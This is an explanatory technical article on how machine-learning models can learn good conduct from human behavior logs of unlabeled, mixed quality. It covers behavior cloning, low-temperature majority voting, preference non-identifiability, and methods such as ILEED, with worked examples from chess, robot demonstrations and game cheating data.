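# Learning good conduct from behavior logs of mixed and unknown quality

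## Behavior logs and the missing quality label

A behavior log is a record of situations and the actions people took in them, kept for some purpose other than training a machine-learning model. Chess sites store games so players can review them, forums store posts, and companies store customer chats. Some logs are very large. The database of Lichess, a free chess site, holds more than 7.5 billion games between humans, according to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026).

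People who build AI systems want behavior logs because they show how humans handle situations that nobody could cover with hand-written rules. But the logs record bad decisions as well as good ones. A log of a million games includes play by beginners, masters, and tired masters, and usually nobody has labeled which moves were good. Learning good conduct from a behavior log means getting a model to act better than the average person in the log without those labels.

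A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one recorded episode, such as a game or conversation, written $\tau = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T))$. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) trains models on 839,942 ranked matches of the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. In these matches, the situation is the match history up to the current frame (positions, damage, the stage, earlier button presses), and the action is the player's next controller input. In a chat log, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

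Robot demonstrations are a borderline case because a person steers the robot arm remotely to produce recordings for training a model. They are included here because the researchers know who was steering. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a collection that includes 300 demonstrations from six operators for each of several tasks. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, so anyone can check how mixed quality affects a model.

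### Why a clone copies the mixture

The simplest way to learn from a log is behavior cloning: training a model to predict the recorded action in each situation, treating all records alike. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which gives a probability for every action $a$ in situation $s$ and has adjustable parameters $\theta$. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, state the standard loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded pairs:

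$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Training lowers this number by raising the probability of whatever people did. The formula has no term for the outcome or for who was acting.

Suppose one situation occurs many times in the log. The loss there equals the entropy of the recorded actions, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded frequencies and the model's probabilities. That divergence is zero only when the two agree, so the best clone reproduces the frequencies exactly. If the records come from several groups of people, with group $k$ supplying a share $P(k\mid s)$ of them and acting according to its own habits $\pi_k$, the result is

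$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \sum_k P(k\mid s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

This is an average of everyone's behavior in the log, weighted by how much each group recorded, regardless of how well it acted.

An invented log of 1,000 episodes illustrates the arithmetic. Each episode is a single choice between "steady" and "gamble". Skilled players played 200 of the episodes and chose steady in 90% of them. Unskilled players played the other 800 and chose steady in 30%. Steady succeeds 80% of the time and gamble 40%, whoever is playing.

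| Player | Choice | Episodes | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Steady | 180 | 144 |
| Skilled | Gamble | 20 | 8 |
| Unskilled | Steady | 240 | 192 |
| Unskilled | Gamble | 560 | 224 |
| All | Both | 1,000 | 568 |

The log contains 420 steady choices and 580 gambles, so a clone chooses steady 42% of the time and succeeds with probability $0.42 \times 0.8 + 0.58 \times 0.4 = 56.8\%$. Unskilled players succeed 52% of the time and skilled players 76%. Always choosing steady would succeed 80% of the time, but skilled players fall short of that because they gamble one time in ten. More than half of the steady choices, 240 of 420, come from unskilled players, so we can't judge how good a choice was just from who made it.

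A clone can sometimes do better than the mixture it imitates by always taking its most probable action, the limiting case of low-temperature sampling. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that a model imitating several experts cannot outperform them when it samples at its learned probabilities but can at low temperature, and it tests both results on chess. This depends on the experts' most common choice being right more often than any one expert is. In the invented log, the most probable action is gamble, which is the wrong choice, so a clone that always took it would succeed 40% of the time, worse than the unskilled players.

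A clone that plays badly may still contain the information it needs to play well. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied a chess model that simulates players at eleven skill settings. The experimenters trained a small readout to pick the best move from the model's internal state at the highest setting only, and it also worked on the internal states at lower settings. The model therefore still held information about good moves when its output imitated weak players.

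### Mixtures in longer episodes

Real trajectories have more than one decision, and the early decisions reveal something about the player. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained only to predict the next character of written chess games. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much better than the same classifier applied to an untrained model. A clone with memory can therefore infer the player's level from the opening and continue at that level, instead of blending a master and a beginner on every move. Its level of play would then vary between games rather than within each game.

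The robomimic results from 2021 are consistent with this. On the Square task, where the arm fits a square nut onto a rod, adding memory raised a clone's success rate from 52.7% to 78.0% on the six-operator data, but only from 78.7% to 84.0% on data from a single proficient operator. Memory probably does more than help the clone tell operators apart, since, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out, people do not act only on what they see at the moment.

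A behavior-cloning model averages over whatever it does not receive as an input. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) points out that a model that cannot see the remaining time plays too strongly in the moments when hurried humans play worst. So even one person's record mixes play of different quality. *AWLS* (2026) shows the averaging in plots of simulated robot movements. It mixed clean demonstrations with copies that had enough added noise to cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. The movements of a behavior clone trained on this mixture spread over both the clean cluster and the noisy one.

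Clones also copy the speed of their demonstrators. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies for Square again, each on 100 demonstrations from either the experienced operators ("Better") or the inexperienced ones ("Worse"). Within robomimic's 25-second limit, the Better clones solved 55% of episodes and the Worse clones 35%. Given 100 seconds, they solved 57% and 52%, so most of the deficit at 25 seconds was due to slowness. Among episodes that needed only one grasp, the Worse clones took 1.95 times as long as the Better clones to get from grasp to success, and the ratio for the human operators was 1.74.

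In the same experiment on Square, with the total held at 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on a half-and-half mixture solved 47% of episodes, while those trained on Worse operators alone solved 52%. This can't happen in the invented one-decision log, where the clone's success rate is exactly the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size. Poor quality can't explain the drop, since it came from replacing half of the Worse demonstrations with Better ones. Guo and colleagues also found, using sets of 40 demonstrations, that pooling the two Better operators gave lower success than training on one of them. Mixing operators seems to lower success in itself, apart from how good each of them is.

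### Return and advantage

Doing better than the mixture requires some measure of outcomes. The return of a trajectory is its total reward or final outcome, $R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In the invented log, the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to turn out than the average action taken in the same situation:

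$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return averaged over the actions people in the log take there. In the example, $V = 0.568$, so the advantage is $+0.232$ for steady and $-0.168$ for gamble.

A single episode can have a high return and a low advantage, or the reverse. Of the 568 expected successes, 232 followed a gamble, and 84 of the failures followed a steady choice. The log records return, which includes luck. Advantage removes the luck but has to be estimated.

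The cloning loss is not a substitute for either. In its summary of the robomimic study, the Stanford AI Lab reported that the saved version of a policy with the best prediction score on held-out data performed 50 to 100% worse than the best-performing version. Janati and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026, when they compared a model of 75 million parameters trained on the whole *Melee* log with one of 10 million parameters whose later training concentrated on winning play by high-ranked players. The larger model predicted held-out controller inputs more accurately overall, but it won 45.4% of its games against a fixed set of other programs, while the smaller model won 69.7%.

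### What a log records about quality

Some logs come with a recorded reward. Robomimic marks whether the robot completed the task in each trajectory, and many games record a score. Even so, someone has chosen what to count. Guo and colleagues estimate that on the Square task, a team using only Worse operators needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations as a team using only Better ones to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. With the same operators but 100 seconds allowed for success, the ratio falls to 1.11.

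More often a log has only a quality proxy, which is something recorded that people take to indicate quality. Lichess games include the players' ratings, the *Melee* replays include rank and the winner of each match, and posts include upvotes. A win is the reward itself if winning is all one wants, but it is only a proxy for good play, since a careless expert still beats a careful beginner. For robot demonstrations, researchers have tried the length of the arm's path and its jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). Both correlate with how well the trained policy does, though *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from relatively simple tasks.

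Some logs have neither. *Cortex* (2026) describes one such log, 40,000 hours of internet gameplay video. The builders of a system called NitroGen recovered button presses from it by reading the controller display that some streamers put on screen. They filtered the footage by action density, which separates busy players from idle ones but does little to separate good ones from bad. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) considers a single dataset that mixes expert and poor trajectories, with no separate expert portion and no reward. Its method adds outside judgment through language labels that mark individual actions as positive.

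Researchers in this field use the word "quality" inconsistently. Belkhale and colleagues complained in 2023 that it was used interchangeably for the demonstrator's proficiency and for how much of the range of situations the data covers. They proposed defining it by how closely the situations the trained policy visits match those the demonstrator visited. This definition is precise, but a consistently bad demonstrator who is easy to copy would score very well on it. The 2026 measurements on Square are based on how many demonstrations it takes to reach a given success rate, which is closer to what a buyer of data would want to know.

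There are four main ways to use a quality signal. Filtering trains only on the records that the signal marks as good enough. Conditioning trains on all records with their quality as an input, then sets that input to high when the model is used. Weighting trains on all records but gives the better ones more weight in the loss. Preference relabeling turns logged events into comparisons of the form "this was better than that" and trains on those.

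### Skill is not conduct

All four methods train a model toward whatever the signal measures, and the signals available in logs mostly measure skill. Riot Games, which publishes *League of Legends* and the shooter *Valorant*, asks its players for more than skill. The code of conduct quoted in its *Playing Fair* (July 2026) reads "Play to Win. Play Fair. Play with Respect.", and a ladder rank measures only the first of these.

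Filtering a game log for high-ranked winners can collect a good deal of play by cheaters. In April 2024, a Riot anti-cheat developer who writes as mirageofpenguins reported that players who used automation scripts well in *League of Legends* won around 80% of their ranked games, and that more than 10% of games in the top tiers, Master and above, had a cheater in them. New anti-cheat software reduced cheating within months. */dev: Vanguard x LoL Retrospective*, a follow-up by the same developer that year, put the rate across all ranked games at about 1 in 200. The reliability of winning and rank as signs of skill therefore depends partly on when the log was recorded.

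The problem persists elsewhere. Chess.com closed 130,000 accounts for fair-play violations in March 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). In the same month, KRAFTON, the publisher of *Battlegrounds Mobile India*, banned 527,899 accounts. According to KRAFTON's *March Anti-Cheat Report* (2026), 29.3% of the bans were in Ace, the second-highest tier it lists, and 0.8% were in Conqueror, the highest. Calculating the rate of cheating in each tier would also require the number of players in that tier.

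Suspiciously good play does not identify the cheats either. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* counted 674 players who had done better than a statistical model predicted at least once in Titled Tuesday, a Chess.com tournament for titled players. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 players who never overperformed. The first group's rate was about five times as high, but the second group was so much larger that the number of cheats was similar, roughly 24 in the first group and 26 in the second.

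An account's rank can even be earned by someone other than its owner. In boosting, a strong player logs into a weaker player's account and raises its rank, so the account's log holds two people's play under one label. Kicevski (2026), in *Riot Penalizes 296,416 Accounts for Rank Manipulation*, reports 296,416 bans and suspensions across Riot's two games since late 2025 for boosting and related offenses. Boosting makes rank unreliable even as a measure of skill, let alone conduct.

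A player may also win honestly while being abusive to everyone in the match. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, analyzed 207 million records from *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, each covering one player in one match. Voice-moderation software had flagged toxic speech in about 4 of every 10,000 records. In a regression that controlled for other factors, higher skill was associated with slightly more toxicity, though queuing with friends was a stronger predictor. The association with skill is small and doesn't show that good players are generally abusive, but these data give no reason to expect that selecting for skill will also select for decency.

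Some publishers keep a separate record of conduct. *Dota 2* gives players a behavior score from 1 to 12,000, which is based on other players' reports and commendations and is independent of the skill rating, according to Hotspawn's *How Behavior Score Works in Dota 2*. This score is also a proxy for conduct, since it depends on what other players choose to report. *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (2014) notes that toxic behavior lacks the fairly clear definition that cheating has, and that toxic players sometimes fail to recognize it in themselves. Better detection can establish whether someone ran a script, but informed judges may still disagree about whether a remark was banter or abuse.

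## What a log can reveal about quality when nobody has labeled it

Suppose the invented log had kept only the choices, 420 steady and 580 gamble, with no outcomes or ranks. An analyst could still discover that two kinds of player produced it. The analyst would need an anchor assumption to say which kind plays better, meaning an assumption from outside the log about which end of an inferred scale is good. Every method that infers quality from unlabeled behavior relies on an anchor assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they use.

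### Two kinds of player in no particular order

Telling the two kinds of player apart requires repeated records of the same people. If every player appears once, the log shows only that 42% of choices were steady, which a uniform population choosing steady 42% of the time would explain as well as the true mixture does. If every player instead appears ten times under a fixed username, an analyst can count each player's steady choices. Skilled players average nine and unskilled players average three. Classifying everyone with seven or more as skilled would misclassify 1.3% of the skilled players and 1.1% of the unskilled ones. Usernames are unnecessary if the trajectories are long, since one long trajectory contains many choices by the same person. That is why a chess model trained only on moves could encode information about the players' ratings.

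The groups may have nothing to do with quality, though. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, distinguish demonstrations that differ because equally good experts work differently from demonstrations that differ in quality. Two strong chess players with different favorite openings would separate as cleanly as a master and a beginner. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, describes a method that groups demonstrations by the reward function that seems to explain each one. It predicted students' decisions in a tutoring program better than the rival methods Islam tried, but the groups it finds correspond to different goals. A separate method in the same dissertation handles quality, but it requires the demonstrations to be ranked. Adding weaker trajectories without the ranking made the learned policy worse.

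Even if the groups do differ in quality, their order is still missing. Imagine two worlds. In world $W_1$, steady succeeds 80% of the time and gamble 40%, as in the original example. In world $W_2$ the two success rates are swapped. Let the players have the same habits in both. The log of choices is then equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(W_1\mid \text{log})}{P(W_2\mid \text{log})}=\frac{P(\text{log}\mid W_1)}{P(\text{log}\mid W_2)}\cdot\frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}=1\cdot\frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

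The log doesn't change the analyst's odds between $W_1$ and $W_2$, and a billion more choices wouldn't either, because they would also multiply the odds by 1. But the correct ranking of the players reverses between the two worlds. In $W_1$, players who usually choose steady succeed 76% of the time and the others 52%. In $W_2$, they succeed 44% of the time and the others 68%. A procedure that uses only the choices must give the same ranking in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

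Good actions are often the common ones, as we would expect if people notice what works and do more of it. But we can't confirm from a log of choices that people learn this way, so "the majority is right" is an anchor assumption. In this log it is wrong, and it would lead us to rate gamble as the better action and the unskilled players as the better players. A column of recorded successes can also serve as an anchor, if we assume that success is what we want.

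### Why simplicity does not settle the order

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018). They asked whether an observer could work out what a person wants from their actions if the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

They describe the person's behavior as a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation, and split it into two parts. The reward function $R$ assigns each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the behavior if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

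Every reward function is compatible with the behavior when paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless of the reward. So even perfect knowledge of what someone does can't rule out any hypothesis about what they want. Guessing wrong can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (the value it loses compared with acting optimally) is at least half of the worst possible regret.

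Scientists usually escape from results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they exhibit three absurd pairs that are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing (reward 0 everywhere), and the planner outputs $\pi$ anyway.
- The person wants exactly what they do (reward 1 for each action taken, 0 for any other) and plans perfectly.
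- The person wants the opposite of what they do and plans perfectly backwards.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of $\pi$. Any compatible pair is enough to produce $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than these.

The sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

and the pair with both signs reversed fits the behavior exactly as well as the original, at the price of two minus signs. In the invented log, one account has the 90% group valuing steady play and usually acting on it. The mirror account has them valuing gambles and usually acting against their own wishes.

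The conclusion that simplicity misleads also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones. This half of the argument is weaker, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. For example, the amount people are willing to pay for goods shifts when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person from one moment to the next.

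A critic can accept all of that and still argue that the sensible pair may be both very complex and the shortest way to generate the behavior, if the person's actual goals and biases produce it. The absurd pairs start from a description of the behavior, so they would then be slightly longer. The same kind of argument also looks suspicious in physics. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

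This reply helps somewhat against the absurd pairs, but it does little to rule out the mirror image. A prior that favors short programs might prefer one sign by a few bits, but which sign it prefers can depend on the programming language, and no amount of data will add to those few bits. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, observes that if a rival theory makes exactly the same predictions as general relativity, it makes no practical difference which we use to predict. With preferences it does make a difference, because a system that pursued $R$ and a system that pursued $-R$ would do opposite things.

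People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Learning good conduct from a log requires less than a full account of human goals. If the log contains two kinds of player and the analyst has already separated them, the analyst needs only one more bit of information to know which kind is better.

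### Assuming that everyone aims at the right action

In VILD, Tangkaratt and colleagues get that bit by assuming that all demonstrators want the same thing and differ only in how well they carry it out. At each step, demonstrator $k$ picks an intended action $a$ from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and then executes a possibly different action $u$:

$$\pi_k(u\mid s)=\int \pi^*(a\mid s)\,p(u\mid s,a,k)\,da$$

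The method estimates each demonstrator's noise together with a reward function that explains the intended actions. It then trains a new policy on that reward by trial and error, so it needs a simulator or a real environment. The assumption that bad actions are unintended seems reasonable when everyone is trying to fit the same nut onto the same rod. It would be a poor assumption for ranked games, where a cheater or an abusive player may intend what they do.

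Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, put a related idea into a simpler formula. When there is a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions, their method, ILEED, models demonstrator $i$ as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where the expertise $\rho_i(s)$ lies between 0 (random choice) and 1 (optimal choice) and may vary with the situation. ILEED needs to know who recorded what, and it finds $\pi^*$ and all the expertise levels together by maximizing the probability of the log. The anchor is the floor at 0. Nobody in this model can do worse than chance, so if people show a strong habit, it has to be a good habit.

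The invented log breaks this assumption, because unskilled players choose the better action only 30% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice. The model can still be fitted. If steady is the best action, an expertise of 0.8 fits the skilled players perfectly, and the closest fit to the unskilled players is random choice. If gamble is the best action, an expertise of 0.4 fits the unskilled players perfectly, and the closest fit to the skilled players is random choice. When each group is treated as one demonstrator, the log is about 2,400 times as probable under the first fit, so maximum likelihood selects steady.

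That is the right answer, whereas a simple majority count gives the wrong one. The calculation favors the skilled players' choice because their 90% habit is further from chance than a 70% habit. But the margin is narrow. If skilled players had supplied 182 or fewer of the 1,000 episodes instead of 200, the same calculation would have given gamble as the answer.

The fit isn't unique either. An expertise of 0.8 with an optimal policy that always plays steady predicts the same choices as an expertise of 1 with an optimal policy that plays steady 90% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method, ILEED, can avoid this confusion if the analyst knows which skills each situation calls for, and if the situations share enough of those skills that changing anyone's estimated expertise in one situation also changes it in others. In practice, ILEED has to learn the skills from the same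 data, so the proof does not apply.

Its best evidence on human data comes from chess. The experimenters divided Lichess players into five groups by rating and fitted ILEED to their king-and-pawn endgames without revealing the order of the groups. Estimated expertise rose with each rating group, from 0.9207 for the weakest fifth to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The correct order suggests that weak players' mistakes in these endgames look enough like noise for the anchor to hold.

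The robot results are harder to interpret. On the Square task, Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with a behavior clone with memory, using seven combinations of the robomimic operators. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average and the clone 61.6%. If the gain came from distinguishing experts from amateurs, it should be largest where the data mix the two. Instead, the gain was about 7 to 8 percentage points on data from a single skill group, 3 to 4 points on pairs of groups, and zero on all six operators together. Each figure comes from three training runs, so some of this pattern may be chance.

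In a small simulated navigation task where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.18 for plain cloning. But the experimenters had generated the bad behavior with the same uniform noise that ILEED's model assumes.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ILEED on more structured mistakes. The bad actions came from a half-trained policy, which is systematically worse than the good one but far from random. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, ILEED scored 1,428 and plain cloning 1,342, while a different imitation method given only the good actions scored 5,660. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, ILEED scored lower than cloning in the same test. So expertise estimation can help a great deal when bad behavior is noisy, but hardly at all when it comes from a consistent policy. The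 assumption that noise makes behavior worse also underlies methods that deliberately add noise to a policy to create ranked examples.

### Assuming that mistakes cancel out

If ILEED's formula were correct, a simpler method would be to clone the whole group and always take the clone's most probable action. The formula spreads random mistakes evenly over all the actions, so anyone with a little expertise chooses the best action more often than any other, and so does the group as a whole. The clone would therefore play optimally without knowing who made each choice. *Transcendence* uses the same formula for its simplest positive result, that a model imitating one noisy expert outperforms that expert at a low enough temperature.

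Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it chooses. In the usual form, a policy at temperature $\tau$ is

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature $\tau=1$, the clone samples actions at their learned probabilities. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it chooses the most probable action almost every time. Because the clone averages everyone's habits, that action is the one with the most support in the log, so lowering the temperature works like a majority vote.

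*Transcendence* proves its results for an idealized setting in which every expert covers every situation, each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given record, and the model has unlimited data and fits it exactly. At temperature $\tau=1$, the model earns only the average of the experts' rewards. At low temperature, it beats the best expert if and only if the experts' majority vote does.

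That last condition matters most, since the theorem does not guarantee that the vote is right. The paper proves that it is right in one case besides the single noisy expert. In that case, several experts each play perfectly in their own territory and choose at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of the territories. In any one territory, one expert's correct votes stand out because the other experts' votes are spread evenly across the possible answers. In both cases the mistakes are uniformly random, so they don't concentrate on one wrong answer.

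The invented log shows the effect of the vote when they do gather. If we swap the group sizes, so that skilled players supply 800 episodes and unskilled players 200, the share of steady choices becomes $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=78\%$. The success rates below are for a clone of each log at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Original log: chooses steady | Original log: succeeds | Swapped log: chooses steady | Swapped log: succeeds |
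|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56.8% | 78% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 53.8% | 93% | 77.1% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 48.6% | 99% | 79.7% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 40.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

With the swapped log, the clone overtakes the skilled players' 76% once the temperature falls below about 0.58, and it ends at 80%, the best possible result. With the original log, lowering the temperature always makes the clone worse. Someone who had only the choices could see that one log leans toward steady and the other toward gamble, but could not tell which log's clone would improve at lower temperatures.

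To test whether the vote works on data from people, *Transcendence* (2024) trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from 2023. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models read the games as text, one character at a time, and were given no board, rules or ratings. The experimenters estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

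At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, which for the first model is several hundred points above anyone in its training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement was concentrated in a small number of positions. Compared with ordinary sampling, near-zero temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000-capped model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way, because choosing the model's most likely move would then remove the blunders.

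*Transcendence* attributes the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players under the 1500 cap chose less varied moves than players under the lower caps. On this account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, whereas a player rated 1500 falls short of 2000 for lack of knowledge. Other 1500 players lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it.

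The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from only three models, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The two models that improved also stopped at about the same level, which could mean there is a limit to how well a model of this size can learn to play from written moves alone, however diverse its data.

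In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues removed some of this uncertainty by simulating the experts. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each expert a copy with a chosen share of the facts replaced by random ones of the same type. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs generated from all the experts' copies. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

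A vote among people who are wrong 80% of the time comes out right because they are wrong in different ways. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer, while the other 80 scatter over many false ones, none of which gets 20 votes. The invented log has only one wrong action, so every mistake counts as a vote for it, and the vote is right only if more than half of the recorded choices are right. Consensus is therefore a better anchor for logs with many possible actions, provided that people don't share their mistakes. When many people hold the same misconception, their votes collect on one false answer, just as they do when there is only one wrong action.

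Abreu and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to be common, and they study a different anchor that can survive them: people act more often where they know what they are doing. Lawyers, for instance, comment more on questions of law than other people do. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_x$ be an expert's expected reward on input $x$, and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the probability that a record of $x$ came from $a$. A model that imitates both can outperform both only if, on average over the test inputs,

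$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

In words, people who are better at something must also tend to supply more of the records of it. In the invented log, with the skilled players as $a$, the product is $(0.76-0.52)\times(0.2-0.8)=-0.144$, which is negative because the less skilled players did most of the playing.

To test this condition, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the knowledge. The model reached high accuracy when many experts wrote almost exclusively about what they knew. A forum where people choose which questions to answer might come close to meeting this condition, but a ranked game won't, because players cannot skip the positions they play badly.

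### Assuming that good players are consistent

A further anchor treats randomness itself as a sign of poor quality. In 2025, Lei, Lee and colleagues, in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, used it to filter game logs that have neither rewards nor usernames. They train a model to predict each player's next action and let it learn one vector of numbers per trajectory, which comes to represent that player's strategy. After training, they give each trajectory $\tau$ a score:

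$$RI(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution over the player's actions at step $t$, and $H$ is the entropy of that distribution. The entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The method trains only on the trajectories with the lowest scores.

In the invented log, the filter correctly keeps the skilled players, whose choices have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and discards the unskilled players, whose choices have an entropy of 0.88 bits. But if the unskilled players had gambled 95% of the time, their entropy would have been 0.29 bits, and the filter would have kept them and discarded the skilled players. Automated cheating is a similar problem, since a script can be more consistent than any person.

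Some games also reward randomness. Lei and colleagues raise this objection to ILEED, using rock-paper-scissors as an example. Choosing uniformly at random is the equilibrium strategy there, so no opponent can exploit it, yet ILEED would assign it an expertise of zero. Lei and colleagues' own score has the same problem because it also treats randomness as a lack of expertise. It is also a sum over steps, so a long game can look more random than a short one merely because it is long.

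They report that filtering improved imitation in two-player Pong, Connect Four and Limit Texas Hold'em. The poker result is surprising, because good poker players depend so much on being unpredictable. Perhaps the weak players in that log were far more erratic than the strong ones. When some results are available, they offer another score, which estimates how badly opponents exploit a strategy and requires the final rewards of fewer than 5% of the trajectories. Researchers who judge robot demonstrations by the smoothness of the movement also treat consistency as a sign of quality.

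### Asking someone who knows

A small amount of trusted information can do what an unlimited amount of unlabeled behavior can't. Go back to the two worlds, and suppose that someone records the outcomes of just twenty episodes: eight successes in ten steady choices and four successes in ten gambles. A success after steady is twice as likely in $W_1$ as in $W_2$, and a failure after steady is a third as likely. For gambles, a success is half as likely in $W_1$ and a failure three times as likely. The odds in favor of $W_1$ therefore change by a factor of

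$$2^8\cdot\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^4\cdot 3^6=1{,}296$$

Pan and colleagues built a method around this division of labor, in which unlabeled data do nearly all of the work and an expert supplies the sign. They assume that two policies produced everything in the log, one good and one bad. Demonstrator $i$ contributes a share $\alpha_i$ of good records:

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

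where each $\rho$ says how often a situation and action occur together. Nobody knows the $\alpha_i$, but they must differ between demonstrators.

The method starts from random guesses for the $\alpha_i$ and trains a model to predict which demonstrator took each action. If two demonstrators differ only in how often they act well, anything that helps tell them apart must also help tell good actions from bad ones. The method uses the current guesses to convert the predictions into a score for each action. It then sets each $\alpha_i$ to the share of that demonstrator's actions that score above one half, and repeats. If the estimates become nearly equal for all demonstrators, it starts again from new guesses.

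At this point the scale may be reversed, with bad actions scored as good and every $\alpha_i$ replaced by $1-\alpha_i$. This is the same reversal as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and it can happen in practice. An expert checks the labels of five situation-action pairs, and if most are wrong, the method reverses the whole scale. On Ant, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five.

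Six demonstrators supplied the actions, with shares of good actions that ranged from 10% to 90%. Once the sign was right, the method sorted more than 99% of the actions correctly and estimated the shares to within 0.004 on average. A policy then trained in the simulator with the method's scores as its reward reached 6,085 on Ant, slightly more than the imitation method that saw only the good actions and more than four times the score of a plain clone.

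The task became harder when all the demonstrators were bad and similar to one another, with only 5% to 15% of each one's actions being good. On a simulated walking robot, the method still ranked the demonstrators correctly, but it estimated their shares of good actions at 18% to 29%, and 57% of the actions it labeled good were bad. Practice in the simulator later reduced that error to about 8%. Before that stage, an expert who checked only actions labeled good would have found most of them wrong and might have reversed a quality scale that was already correct. The choice of records to show the expert therefore matters when the groups are hard to separate.

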